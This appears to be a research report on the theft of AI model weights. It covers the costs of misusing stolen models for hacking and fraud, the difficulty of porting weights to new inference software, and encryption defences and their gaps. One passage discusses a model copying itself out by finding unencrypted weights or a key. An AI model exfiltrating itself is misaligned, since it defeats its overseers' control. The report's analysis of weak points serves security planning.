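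For an individual, it therefore matters how long smaller models on ordinary hardware take to match today's best models. In its latest estimate for consumer hardware, from August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single top gaming card, Nvidia's RTX 5090, could run models that matched the best performance of 6 to 12 months earlier. The card then cost less than $2,500. Epoch warned that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer.

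Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives newer estimates for open-weight models of any size, most of which need much more memory than a gaming card has. Open-weight models lagged the best closed models by an average of four months from January to May 2026, and by six to seven months on hacking in October. *How far behind are open models?* supports the warning about benchmarks, putting the lag at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see.

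Models that run on small machines have improved quickly. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* tracks the best open-weight model that would run on a 128 GB MacBook Pro at five tokens a second or more. The best model's score on an index of general ability rose from 10 in May 2024 to 47 in May 2026. Those scores come from the full-precision versions, so the compressed versions that run on the laptop would do slightly worse.

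In a talk, *The Desktop Frontier* (Osman, 2026), Ahmad Osman of Osmantic predicted that a single RTX 5090, a gaming card, would be able to run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 in roughly 18 months. GLM-5.2 was already some months behind the closed models, so this implies a total lag of about two years, which is longer than Epoch's estimate. This is only one person's forecast, but a lag of one to two years seems plausible for demanding work.

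These lags limit how long stolen weights give their holder an advantage. If thieves take a frontier model today, anyone with a server can probably get similar ability from an open-weight model within a year, and anyone with a gaming card can perhaps do so a year after that. Most individuals may never have enough memory to run the stolen model at home, but this only delays their access to similar abilities.

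### How much computing different harms require

The table compares three kinds of harmful use at the speeds reported for Kimi K3. The token counts are rough assumptions, and the times cover generating the output but not processing the input.

| Use | Tokens written | Workstation with the pruned model (0.48 tokens a second) | Server with B200 chips (20 tokens a second for one task, 120 in total) |
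|---|---|---|---|
| One answer with reasoning | 10,000 | 6 hours | 8 minutes |
| One long agent run | 1 million | 24 days | 14 hours |
| A million short messages | 200 million | 13 years | 19 days |

Computing power is hardly a barrier to someone who wants only a few answers. A person who wants help with one dangerous question could leave a workstation running overnight or rent a server for an hour. The main drawback of limited memory is lower-quality answers, because a model pruned to fit may have lost the relevant knowledge. The case of needing only a few answers matches the exception in Ord's revised paper, and it covers some of the worst harms that people worry about.

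AISI tested several OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), nobody had deliberately planted a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network without human help in all 12 of its runs. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

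Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) summarises several caveats to this result. AISI switched off the model's safeguards against hacking, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model extra access at the start. Because of the last two, a real company might be considerably harder to attack. The missing safeguards matter less for a stolen model, since a thief could remove them anyway.

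The $168 is an estimate of what it cost to use the model on a commercial service and does not cover the hardware a thief would have to obtain. The size of GPT-6.2 Astra is not public. If it needed the same sixteen H200 chips as Kimi K3 and ran as fast as it did in AISI's test, renting the chips for 15.4 hours would cost about $1,060, roughly six times as much. A less efficient inference stack would take longer and cost more. Even so, a few thousand dollars is not much for an attack on a company, and the thief could use the server's spare capacity to attack several networks at once.

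Zero Energy also provides some evidence against the assumption in Ord's example that trained models do not improve over time. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, at a median cost of $429, and its successor did the same work for less than half that. More computing might have helped the oldest model, but better weights made the task possible and cheap. Stealing the newest weights would therefore have been very valuable to an attacker.

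Open-weight models can already do some of this work. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases before users had received the updates, at roughly $1,000 each. A thief gains only a stolen model's advantage over models that are free to download, which in hacking is currently about half a year of progress.

The server in the table would take 19 days to write a million personalised fraud messages. At Featherless' median price for eight H200s, that would cost about $16,000, or 1.6 cents a message. The speed figure comes from B200 chips, which are newer than H200s and probably cost more to rent, but software built to serve many requests at once would probably be faster than what Unsloth used.

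But fraudsters may not need a frontier model. A MacBook Pro running gpt-oss-120B at 50 tokens a second could write the same million messages in about 46 days, and a second laptop would halve the time. A stolen frontier model is therefore most expensive to use for mass fraud, where it probably adds least to what criminals already have. It adds more in long agent runs, which cost thousands of dollars at most.

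### What the barrier means for each kind of holder

An **individual** cannot run a model the size of Kimi K3 at a useful speed on a personal computer. Buying the servers is out of reach for nearly everyone, and the versions that fit on a workstation are slow, damaged or both. This is a real limit on continuous use at home. It does little to stop someone who can rent chips for a few hours, for whom the provider's checks on customers may be a bigger obstacle than the price. (An escaped model would face a similar problem in obtaining chips.)

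Individuals without the hardware to run a leaked model could also use it by paying someone else to host it. Featherless offered Kimi K3 from the day of its release, with plans starting at $25 a month. A reputable company would presumably refuse to host stolen weights, but a criminal group with two servers could sell access to them.

For a funded company or criminal group, $50,000 a month is about the cost of a few skilled employees. Such a group can run the full model, and memory and computing power mainly limit how many copies it can run. Kidd's claim that terrorist groups would struggle to use a stolen model looks weaker than it did when a single puzzle cost $3,000. It may still hold for a group that has little money or technical skill, or that wants sustained, large-scale output, but probably not for one that needs only a few dozen agent runs. A fraudster who wants very large volumes of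 output will do better with a cheap open-weight model than with a stolen one of this size.

For a **state** with its own data centres, the cost of running one copy, or even hundreds, is negligible. Computing power matters only at a much larger scale, for example if a government wants to use a stolen model across its economy or to speed up its own AI research. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. A state with fewer chips than a rival could not match its total output by stealing the rival's model weights, which supports Kidd's point about competition between countries. But the Horinger data centre still has far more computing power than the sixteen chips needed to run Kimi K3, and would be ample for espionage or cyberattacks.

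## Inference software as a barrier

A state with its own data centres still needs software that runs a stolen model correctly on its chips. If the thief took the weights but not the developer's inference stack, someone has to write a new stack or adapt an existing one. Kimi K3 is a useful example because Moonshot gave it an unusual design and several groups published detailed notes on getting it to run.

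### What the software has to reproduce

An inference stack has to carry out the operations the developer used in training, in the same order and with nearly the same precision. vLLM is a popular open-source stack for serving models to many people at once. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) describes several ways Kimi K3 departs from the standard design, each of which required new code.

The biggest departure is in attention, the operation through which a model uses earlier text. In standard attention, the software stores numbers for every earlier token and rereads them all to compute the next token. Most of Kimi K3's layers instead keep a running summary of fixed size and update it with each token, which saves a lot of memory on long texts. Every fourth layer still uses full attention, so the software has to maintain two kinds of memory and keep both at exactly the same point in the text. According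 to a preview of the work (vLLM, 2026), the hardest part is reusing stored results when two requests begin with the same text, because a saved summary is valid only at the exact token where the software saved it.

Kimi K3 also connects its layers differently. In a standard model, each layer adds its result to a running total, but in Kimi K3 each layer takes in a weighted mix of what earlier groups of layers produced.

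The model's number format also caused extra work. Moonshot stores Kimi K3's experts in MXFP4, a 4-bit format. vLLM already had fast code for MXFP4, but that code did not support a function the model applies inside its experts. Until the developers added support, vLLM would fall back on slower code.

Inference software also has to format the prompt correctly. Many open-weight models come with a template that the software fills in with the conversation, while Kimi K3 comes with a Python program that builds the sequence of tokens directly. In *Kimi K3 GGUF*, the Hugging Face user GrEarl describes adapting a template that someone else had translated from that program. GrEarl then compared its output with that of Moonshot's program until all 28 test cases matched exactly.

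The software also has to split the model's output into reasoning, answer and tool calls (the commands that scaffolding carries out). If it splits the output wrongly, the scaffolding may never receive a command that the model wrote correctly.

Sampling settings control how the software picks a token from the model's scores. For ordinary use of Kimi K3, Unsloth gives a temperature of 1.0, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and a top-p of 0.95, which drops the least likely tokens. With other values, the model still writes, but its text may be repetitive or erratic, as the first users of LLaMA found.

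### Mistakes that leave the model running

Some porting mistakes stop a model from loading. GrEarl's first upload of Kimi K3 could not have loaded on any machine, partly because it lacked the model's vocabulary and used names longer than llama.cpp allows. Mistakes like these usually produce an error message that points to the cause.

Other mistakes are harder to spot. Arithmetic on slightly wrong numbers still produces numbers, so the software usually computes scores and picks a token despite the error. It can check that a table of weights has the right dimensions, but not that it is using the table correctly.

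Small errors can also build up as a model generates text. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next model ran on an unfinished version of llama.cpp, but SkyMind complained in *Qwen/Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking* that even the smaller models broke down completely after 139 tokens, and blamed a loss of precision in the calculations. Tests that used only one-sentence answers might have missed the problem.

The same file can also work on one chip and fail on another. prometheusAIR avoided three compressed number formats when making the pruned version of Kimi K3 because llama.cpp's code for them produced garbage output without warning on some of Nvidia's newer graphics cards.

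A common test for such faults is perplexity, which measures how well the model predicts a sample of text. A perplexity of 1 means perfect prediction, and 50 means the model is on average as unsure as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely tokens. AtomicChat's *Kimi-K3-GGUF*, the notes to another set of compressed versions, says that a broken conversion gives a perplexity in the tens or hundreds, or no number at all. But running this test on plain text does not reveal mistakes in the prompt format or in the code that separates out tool calls. Comparing with a correct version helps to find those.

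### How long ports have taken

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026 and released the weights on 27 July. vLLM supported it the same day on Nvidia and AMD chips.

llama.cpp, the stack that Gerganov began as a way to run LLaMA on a MacBook, took a little longer. On 28 July a user told GrEarl that the complete text model was running on an unofficial branch of llama.cpp, on a server with eight Nvidia B200 chips. It produced about 17.5 tokens a second, answered factual questions coherently and wrote well-formed tool calls.

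The branch could still return an empty answer because it had no code for separating Kimi K3's output, and it crashed on machines without a graphics chip. AtomicChat soon had a modified version that supported images and ran on a server without a graphics chip at 1.82 tokens a second.

Official support took longer. On 5 August, AtomicChat still warned in its notes that the official llama.cpp would reject Kimi K3's files. 0dev's *llama.cpp Release b10853 Adds Recurrent-State Rollback Support for Kimi-K3* describes an official release, out by 8 September, that added another feature for the model, so basic support was presumably in place by then.

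Two earlier models with unusual attention took much longer to reach llama.cpp. vLLM (2025) supported Qwen3-Next on 11 September 2025. llama.cpp's *model : Qwen3 Next*, the entry for the finished port, lists many corrections, including one labelled "BROKEN: chunking" and another in which a contributor asked whether somebody had swapped the rows and columns of a result. The port was available by mid-February 2026, when Weekly Project News' *Weekly GitHub Report for Llama.cpp* (2026) covered a user's complaint that a Qwen3-Next model ran several times slower than expected on ordinary processors.

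The other model was DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It uses sparse attention, in which a small component selects the earlier tokens that matter and the model ignores the rest. Both vLLM and SGLang (2025), another server stack, supported the model on the day of its release. A llama.cpp release with the same feature was out by 29 May 2026.

| Model | Support in server software | Support in llama.cpp | Delay |
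|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 27 July 2026 | Unofficial: 28 July 2026 | 1 day |
| Kimi K3 | 27 July 2026 | Official: between 5 August and 8 September 2026 | 9 days to 6 weeks |
| Qwen3-Next | 11 September 2025 | By mid-February 2026 | Up to 5 months |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 29 September 2025 | By 29 May 2026 | Up to 8 months |

These delays depended on how many volunteers were interested as well as how hard the work was. The published changes for DeepSeek's sparse attention in llama.cpp (2026) date from March 2026 onwards, more than five months after the model came out, so much of the delay may have been spent waiting for someone to take on the job. Kimi K3 also came later, when the developers of both stacks could reuse parts of their work on related designs. vLLM's developers, for example, started with code they had written for another kind of running summary and replaced it when it proved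 slow.

People can sometimes run a model without implementing the hard part of its design. GLM-5.2 also uses sparse attention, but according to llama.cpp's *model : glm-dsa load DSA indexer tensors as optional*, the software loaded but did not use the weights of the component that selects tokens, and ran the model with full attention. Full attention takes more computation on long texts and may change the output somewhat, but it let people run the model before anyone had finished the port.

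A finished port may still be slow. On sixteen of Nvidia's GB300 chips, vLLM ran Kimi K3 at 118 tokens a second for a single user, and at 370 when a small extra model drafted several tokens at a time for Kimi K3 to check. The llama.cpp branch managed about 17.5 on eight chips of a slightly older type. The comparison is rough because the branch ran a compressed version of the model, but it suggests that a thief with hastily written software would pay considerably more for each token.

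### How much quality faulty software costs

The best-documented faulty port is that of Kimi K2, Kimi K3's predecessor. Moonshot published a test of 4,000 requests, many of which should lead the model to call a tool. On Moonshot's own service, the model made 1,286 tool calls, all valid. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* reports that the same test on vLLM produced only 218 valid calls, about 17% as many.

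The author traced the problem to three mismatches between the software and the model:

- vLLM left out the marker that tells the model its turn has begun, so the model often carried on with plain text instead of replying. For security reasons, vLLM passed on only those settings that a model's files explicitly declared, and Kimi K2's files had not declared this one.
- When an earlier message was empty, vLLM converted it into a list, and the template inserted the list's programming notation into the conversation.
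- The model sometimes labelled a tool call in a slightly different format from the official one, and vLLM then threw away the whole call.

Moonshot's engineers corrected the template files and explained why the model sometimes used the wrong labels. In the repeat test, the number of valid calls rose to about 1,000 (the post gives both 971 and 1,007). About 318 other calls were invalid, often because the model called tools that were not in the request. Moonshot's service has an extra component that blocks such calls as the model writes them, but vLLM did not yet have one. The port was still worse than the original, even with the weights, the documentation and the developer's help.

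Companies that host models commercially make similar mistakes. Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* says that Kimi K2 performed inconsistently across the companies serving it. The company's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* reports that many of the odd scores users complained about came from wrong sampling settings. Further tests found "widespread" differences between outside providers and Moonshot's own service. Moonshot competes with these providers, so it has an interest in publicizing their faults. Neither post gives scores for individual companies.

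Scores for individual companies do exist for OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. In August 2025 the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave the model the same mathematics competition 32 times through each of several providers. Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, lists the results:

| Provider | Score in the first test | Score on 20 August |
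|---|---|---|
| Cerebras, Fireworks and several others | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Parasail | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Groq | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| Amazon | 83.3% | 80.0% |
| Microsoft Azure | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| CompactifAI | 36.7% | Not listed |

Azure was using an old version of vLLM that ignored requests to reason at length, so the model always reasoned at a medium level. Microsoft fixed this within days. CompactifAI's low score probably has a different cause, since the company sells heavily compressed models. Apart from CompactifAI, the worst provider still got 80% of the answers right. A thief whose software was as faulty as Azure's would have a somewhat weaker but still very useful model.

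Compression allows much worse mistakes. Unsloth measured a perplexity, where lower is better, of 1.46 for the full Kimi K3 and 2.58 for its own 594 GB version. Versions made by others scored 54.56 at 619 GB and 96 at 725 GB. These larger files keep more of the original information and should score better, so the loss must come mainly from how people made them. Unsloth was comparing its own work with that of rivals, but AtomicChat also made a sound version of about the same size. The most likely next token from its 590 GB version matched that of AtomicChat's reference version 78.7% of the time, close to the 78.9% that Unsloth reports for its own. The two groups used different test texts, so these percentages are only roughly comparable.

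A sound conversion requires little equipment. GrEarl did not own enough hardware to run Kimi K3, but rebuilt 92 of the file's 94 parts in under 40 minutes on Nvidia A10 chips, for an estimated $7.66. Other people then tested the result.

### Faults in serving Claude

Anthropic runs its Claude models on Nvidia GPUs, Google TPUs and Amazon Trainium chips. A frontier model can therefore run on very different hardware, at least when its developer ports it. But the developer can make mistakes too. In *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), Anthropic described three overlapping faults that made Claude's answers worse in August and early September that year.

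One fault, largely unrelated to the chips, sent some requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for longer texts. In the worst hour, it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. The other two faults arose on Google's TPUs. A wrong setting sometimes gave high scores to tokens that rarely belonged in the answer, so Thai or Chinese characters could appear in replies to English questions. A change to the code that picks tokens also exposed a fault in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip. This fault sometimes made the software choose from the wrong set of tokens.

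Anthropic took about a month to fix the first fault. Its routine tests had missed the decline in quality, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Anthropic's engineers needed weeks even with the original code and a correct version for comparison, so a thief could easily run a damaged model without knowing it. But the thief would also benefit from the model's ability to recover from mistakes. Most of Claude's users got normal answers throughout, and a stolen model with similar faults would still do most of what the thief wanted.

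### Porting without the developer's help

The main objection to relying on these cases is that everyone involved had help. Moonshot gave vLLM details of Kimi K3's architecture before releasing the weights, and contributed the first version of the code. Engineers at Nvidia and AMD wrote code for their own chips, and selected companies tested the result in advance. According to vLLM's preview, same-day support is "rarely one pull request written after a release announcement". The zero-day delay for server software therefore does not include this preparation, which a thief would have to start after getting the weights.

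The volunteers working on llama.cpp had less help, but they could still read Moonshot's code and settings. GrEarl's notes give examples of details missing from the weights. In each of the relevant layers, one set of numbers has 128 entries, but the model uses only the first 96. A constant used to encode each token's position appears only as a default value in Moonshot's code. The weights contain 896 experts per layer, but their size and number don't show that the router should choose 16 for each token. Skilled engineers could probably work out such details by trial and error, but each would take time, and a wrong guess may be hard to notice if it makes the model only slightly worse.

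Nobody seems to have published an attempt to run a modern frontier model from the weights alone, so the delay in that case is unknown. It would probably be longer than the one day for Kimi K3, but there are several reasons to think it might not be very long.

A thief may take the inference code as well as the weights. Any server running the model also holds this code, which is tiny compared with the weights, so an intruder who can copy terabytes of weights can probably copy the code too. Thieves took both from NovelAI in 2022. Stolen code might still depend on the developer's internal systems or on chips the thief cannot get. Chips would be less of a problem with a model like Claude, which its developer already runs on widely available Nvidia hardware.

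A thief may also be able to start from inference software already adapted to an earlier model with the same architecture. Handy AI's *Model Drop* notes that companies could replace one Kimi K2 model's weights with the next one's without changing the rest of their setup, because the models shared an architecture. Moonshot ended that compatibility when it released Kimi K3. A thief who stole a closed model with an unpublished design would have no such shortcut unless someone had already leaked the code for an earlier version.

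AI can now do much of the programming. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner describes how Claude, supervised by one engineer, took 11 days to rewrite Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, in the programming language Rust. The original had about 535,000 lines of code. People already use AI on inference software too. The contributor who added DeepSeek's sparse attention to llama.cpp disclosed that AI had helped find bugs in the code for Nvidia chips.

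Judging from Sumner's case, AI would also speed up porting a stolen model. Sumner had the complete original program, so Claude could check the new version against it. A thief with stolen code would be in a similar position and might adapt it to other chips in days or weeks. But a thief with only the weights would have no program to translate and would need to reconstruct the design first. AI would probably help with that too, but the Bun rewrite gives little evidence of how much.

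Finding subtle mistakes may depend more on having something to compare with. If the developer already sells access to the stolen model, the thief can use the public service to see how it should behave, much as vLLM's author used Moonshot's. If the developer has not released the model, the thief might not be able to tell whether poor results come from a faulty port or from the model itself.

### What a delay is worth

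Stolen models are currently about half a year ahead of freely downloadable models at hacking, so even a temporary delay in running one can be valuable. An eight-month delay, like the longest one for llama.cpp, would use up the whole lead, and a one-week delay would use up about 4% of it.

States and well-funded groups are more likely to face the shorter delay. They can use server chips, for which software was ready on the first day in all three cases above, and they can pay engineers to write a port that volunteers might leave untouched for months. Most individuals cannot write a port and have to wait for someone else to publish one.

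Faulty inference software hinders some uses far more than others. Someone who wants one answer can ask several times and ignore a stray Thai character in the output. An agent may need hundreds of tool calls in a row, and with Kimi K2's original fault on vLLM, only about one in six would have succeeded.

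## Encrypting weights so that only approved chips can open them

Encryption could make stolen weights unusable if they can be decrypted only inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off region of a chip, and the thief can't get the key. Large files and unfamiliar software only add expense and delay.

### How a server gets the key

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a design for this in detail. Their paper, from June 2025, sets out principles and does not say that Anthropic runs Claude this way. The main steps are:

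1. The developer encrypts the finished weights and architecture, and can then keep the files in ordinary cloud storage. A key service, which is a separate system, controls access to the key.
2. A server that is going to run the model starts a small program inside a trusted execution environment. The program can communicate with the rest of the machine through only one channel. It contains no secrets, because anyone could study a copy of it, and it can load many different models.
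3. The hardware computes a fingerprint of the program and signs it with a private key that only the hardware holds. This signed proof is called an attestation. It also includes a temporary public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message that only this program can read.
4. The key service checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with its list of approved programs. If both are correct, it encrypts the key to the weights with the temporary public key and sends it back. The server's other software passes the message along but cannot read it.
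5. The program decrypts the weights inside the trusted execution environment and starts answering requests.

Even a tiny change to the program changes its fingerprint. If a machine operator added a line that saves the decrypted weights to a disk, the key service would refuse the program's request for the key. This check only protects the weights if the approved program was safe to begin with, so Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend that the developer and the hosting company both be able to read its source code and confirm that the finished program matches it.

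Large models run mostly on GPUs, which could not be protected this way until 2023, according to elsiejang1's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*. Nvidia's H100 can decrypt data itself, switch off its debugging features and produce its own attestation. If a chip lacks these functions, the developer can attach it to the main processor's trusted execution environment. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say this is "not airtight", because the weights travel from the processor to the chip unencrypted. The weights are only as secure as the weakest chip and data centre in use, as elsiejang1 points out, so a developer that serves a model on several types of chip, as Anthropic does, has to protect all of them.

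The developer also has to decide where to run the key service. A cloud provider's built-in service is the most convenient, but an intruder who takes over the developer's administrator account could change the rules and approve their own request. The developer could avoid this by running the service on its own machines, but would then have to build the service securely and protect its connection to the servers. It could also put the key service inside the trusted execution environment, so that the key never leaves it. This is hard to engineer, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that RAND's two highest security levels effectively require it.

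### What OpenAI and RAND asked for, and what companies have built

RAND's 2024 study strongly recommended confidential computing, which means processing data inside trusted execution environments, for models whose theft would be especially dangerous. According to a summary by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND said that the environment should resist physical attacks, that the key should be created and kept inside it, and that the code running there should have passed an audit. RAND also recommended more ordinary controls, including encrypting weights in storage and in transit, posting guards, and making regular backups, though each backup is another copy to protect.

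OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (May 2024) makes a similar proposal. It calls for GPUs that can prove they are genuine, and for weights that stay encrypted until a GPU loads them. It also suggests giving each GPU a unique cryptographic identity, so that a developer could encrypt weights for a particular group of chips and GPUs belonging to anyone else could not decrypt them. OpenAI called the technology "nascent". Trusted execution environments on ordinary processors had already had vulnerabilities, and OpenAI did not expect the GPU versions to be flawless. TechRadar reports that OpenAI's hardware chief has also called for secure execution paths in processors and AI chips.

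Cloud customers can now rent much of this technology. Lugani and Narjala (2026), in *Verifiable, private AI*, announced a preview of Google machines that extend confidential computing to one of Nvidia's recent Blackwell GPUs. Support for the older H100 generation had become generally available in Google's service for sharing sensitive data. Customers of that service can have Intel check the attestation before they release a key, so they don't have to rely on Google's word. Cohere, another AI developer, sells Model Vault Encrypted, which uses the same Intel service, according to Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer*. A forum post, *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, says Apple, Google and Meta all have systems of this kind in production.

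Companies mostly sell confidential computing as a way to keep customers' data private. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat protecting users' data and protecting weights as separate goals. A service that hides users' questions from its host may still leave readable copies of the weights elsewhere. So the spread of confidential computing doesn't show that frontier developers have secured their weights.

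The slowdown seems tolerable. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026), in *CloakLM*, put the extra delay at about 10–20% and say this is partly why most inference runs without the protection. Lugani and Narjala describe the effect on Google's new machines as "minimal", but they are promoting the product.

Standards for the most demanding cases are still at an early stage. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out a first version of the requirements for RAND's highest security level. A system at that level could plausibly stop a top-priority operation by the world's most capable states. In August, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposed purpose-built facilities for the same level, with devices that let data flow in only one direction. The agenda of a July workshop held by NIST (2026), the US standards agency, lists talks on the SL5 standard,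 a RAND standard for a lower level and a government framework for AI data centres.

### Gemini on customers' own servers

Google offers a version of its Gemini models that runs in a customer's own building, so it has a strong reason to protect the weights from the machine's owner. Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API* explains that the customer buys and maintains a Google-certified server, and Google supplies and manages the software. The product runs only on certified hardware.

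The certified server has two Intel processors and eight Nvidia H200 GPUs, according to Google Cloud. Customers must give Google the machine's identification details before a Google technician visits to install the software. The model then runs in confidential virtual machines, which are trusted execution environments large enough to hold a whole operating system. These virtual machines need a constant internet connection so that Google can keep checking the attestation. If the connection fails for more than 30 minutes, they shut down until it returns. Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation* says this combination protects both the customer's prompts and the weights while they are in use.

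This is a strict form of environment dependence, because the model stops working when it loses contact with its developer. Someone who stole the server would have half an hour before it shut down, unless they could also defeat the trusted execution environment. The documentation lists only one supported model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is well behind Google's best. Google announced previews of newer Flash models in April 2026 (Sambi, 2026, *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud*), but Flash is its line of faster, cheaper models, so Google is not risking its most capable weights with this product.

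Cirrascale, a cloud company, sells a version of Gemini that can stay disconnected from the internet. In VentureBeat's *Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026), its chief executive, Dave Driggers, says that the weights exist only in memory that loses its contents when the power goes off. Tampering supposedly shuts the machine down and leaves a marker, and the customer then has to return the machine. Driggers has a commercial interest in these claims, and Sambi's announcement, which also covers disconnected servers, does not explain how Google protects the weights on them.

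A disconnected server can't report to Google every half hour, so the protection depends entirely on the hardware in the customer's building. According to VentureBeat, even physical possession of the machine does not give access to the model. Physical attacks on similar hardware make that claim hard to accept without independent tests.

### Which thefts encryption stops

The table applies to a system that follows the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic and has no serious flaws.

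| What the thief has | Does the design stop the theft? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the encrypted files | Yes | The thief has no key |
| Control of the server's operating system, as a curious machine operator might have | Yes | The readable weights are in memory that the operating system can't access |
| An altered version of the loading program | Yes | Its fingerprint is not on the approved list |
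| A readable copy from training, research or a backup | No | The copy never needed the key |
| Control of the key service | No | The thief can release the key |
| Authority to change the key service's rules | No | The thief can approve their own request |
| Control of an account that can use the model | Only in part | The thief can't copy the weights but can use the model where it is |

The largest gap is probably the readable copies of the weights outside the inference system. Developers need the weights to train and study their models, but the paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic covers only inference. For the most dangerous models, the paper suggests either training inside a trusted execution environment or destroying the readable copies as soon as the encrypted version is ready. Destroying them would make it harder to continue training or to examine how the model works, unless researchers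 could also do that work inside a trusted execution environment.

Whether encryption could have prevented the earlier leaks depends on where each copy came from. Mistral could perhaps have stopped the Miqu leak by giving its customer a sealed server, as Google now does, because the employee would have had no readable files to upload. Meta could not have protected LLaMA this way without changing the purpose of the release, which was to let researchers work with the weights directly. The intruders at Fireworks AI reached incomplete models, and encryption that covers only inference would not have helped if those models were still in training.

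Encryption can also reduce how much data a thief has to take from a well-guarded system. If the developer keeps the encrypted weights somewhere less secure, as the design allows, a thief might copy them from there and then need only the key. A cap on uploads might catch someone copying a large model's weights, but it would never catch a key, which is typically only 32 bytes long. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging every use of the key service, and perhaps keeping it offline except when a server needs to load a particularly dangerous model.

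A thief could also keep the encrypted files and wait for a way to decrypt them, such as a future breach of the key service or a powerful quantum computer. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list this as a risk. It seems less serious for weights than for most state secrets, because open-weight models would probably overtake the stolen model long before the thief could decrypt it.

The design would also make it harder for a model to copy itself out. Receiving and producing text doesn't give a model access to its own weights, so it would have to find an unencrypted copy elsewhere or obtain the key. A model working as an engineer for its developer might have permissions that help with either, as a human employee might.

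### Scrambling the weights in GPU memory

Even with confidential computing, Nvidia's GPUs hold the weights unencrypted in their main memory and protect them by restricting which programs can read that memory. Jain and colleagues explain that a GPU reads the weights so often during inference that encrypting them there would slow it down far too much. Someone who could bypass these restrictions and copy the memory would therefore get the unencrypted weights.

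CloakLM, which Jain and colleagues published in June 2026, makes such a copy harder to use. Inference software normally puts each part of a model in one large, continuous block of memory, in a predictable order. CloakLM shuffles the order of the layers and scatters their contents across memory in 2 MB pieces. It also fills the spare capacity of the connection between the processor and the GPU with harmless traffic, which slows down anyone copying data through it. The inference software keeps a map of where everything is, so the model's output doesn't change.

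The threat model covers an attacker in the same data centre who can see raw memory or data travelling between chips but has not broken into the server that runs the model. Examples are another customer's machine, a GPU on the same internal network and a person with physical access. Jain and colleagues assume the attacker already knows the model's architecture and has at least one correct answer to test a reconstruction against. They exclude attackers who control the server's operating system, since those attackers could read the map. Unlike confidential computing, CloakLM therefore does not protect against a curious machine operator with that level of control.

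In the main test, the researchers copied GPU memory and tried to put the pieces back in order. They rebuilt 11 GB of a Llama model in about eight hours without CloakLM, but could not rebuild even 64 MB in the same time when CloakLM was used. At 2 MB per piece, 64 MB is 32 pieces, which can be arranged in about 2.6 × 10³⁵ orders, far too many to try one by one.

But the pieces still contain the real weights, and the calculation assumes the attacker has no better method than trial and error. Jain and colleagues accept that determined attackers may eventually get around CloakLM. Their stated aim is to make reconstruction cost more than training an equivalent model. An eight-hour test can't show that they have achieved this for a frontier model, which might cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train.

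The overhead is small. Jain and colleagues found no measurable slowdown during normal use, but reshuffling the memory takes up to three seconds. The extra traffic adds about 9 seconds to loading a model with 8 billion weights and 36 seconds for one with 30 billion. The method increases the time needed to copy 48 GB out of memory from 45 seconds to more than eight minutes.

The largest model tested had 30 billion weights, about 1% as many as Kimi K3, and ran on two GPUs. Jain and colleagues simulated one of the attacks in software because they lacked the equipment to carry it out. In that test, a copied image classifier protected by CloakLM did no better than guessing, but the classifier was far simpler than a chatbot. CloakLM looks like a low-overhead addition to encryption, but it has been tested too little so far for a developer to rely on it alone.

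### Physical attacks on trusted hardware

Developers have tried for years to protect models on devices that other people own, with poor results. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Mind Your Weight(s)*, examined 46,753 popular mobile apps and identified 1,468 that used machine learning. About 41% of these did not protect their models. The researchers extracted the models from 66% of the apps that did, using what they called unsophisticated techniques. The study mostly shows how weak app makers' ordinary protections were, so it is weak evidence of how well a server with a well-designed trusted execution environment would protect a model.

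Older attacks have also broken Arm's and Intel's trusted execution environments, as Oesch, Weber and colleagues (2026) mention in *Toward Secure AI at the Edge*, a review from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. They conclude that nobody should assume such hardware will protect a model on a device an attacker has captured, and that anyone claiming it does should state which physical attacks they tested.

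The most relevant recent attack is *TEE.fail*, which affects servers with Intel and AMD processors. SecurityWeek reports that researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech discovered it and that it requires physical access to the machine. The equipment costs under $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025), whereas earlier work had put the cost of a similar set-up at about $170,000. The researchers obtained secret keys from both companies' trusted execution environments, in some cases including the attestation keys of fully updated machines. They also showed that stolen attestation keys could undermine Nvidia's GPU protection, allowing AI workloads to run unprotected.

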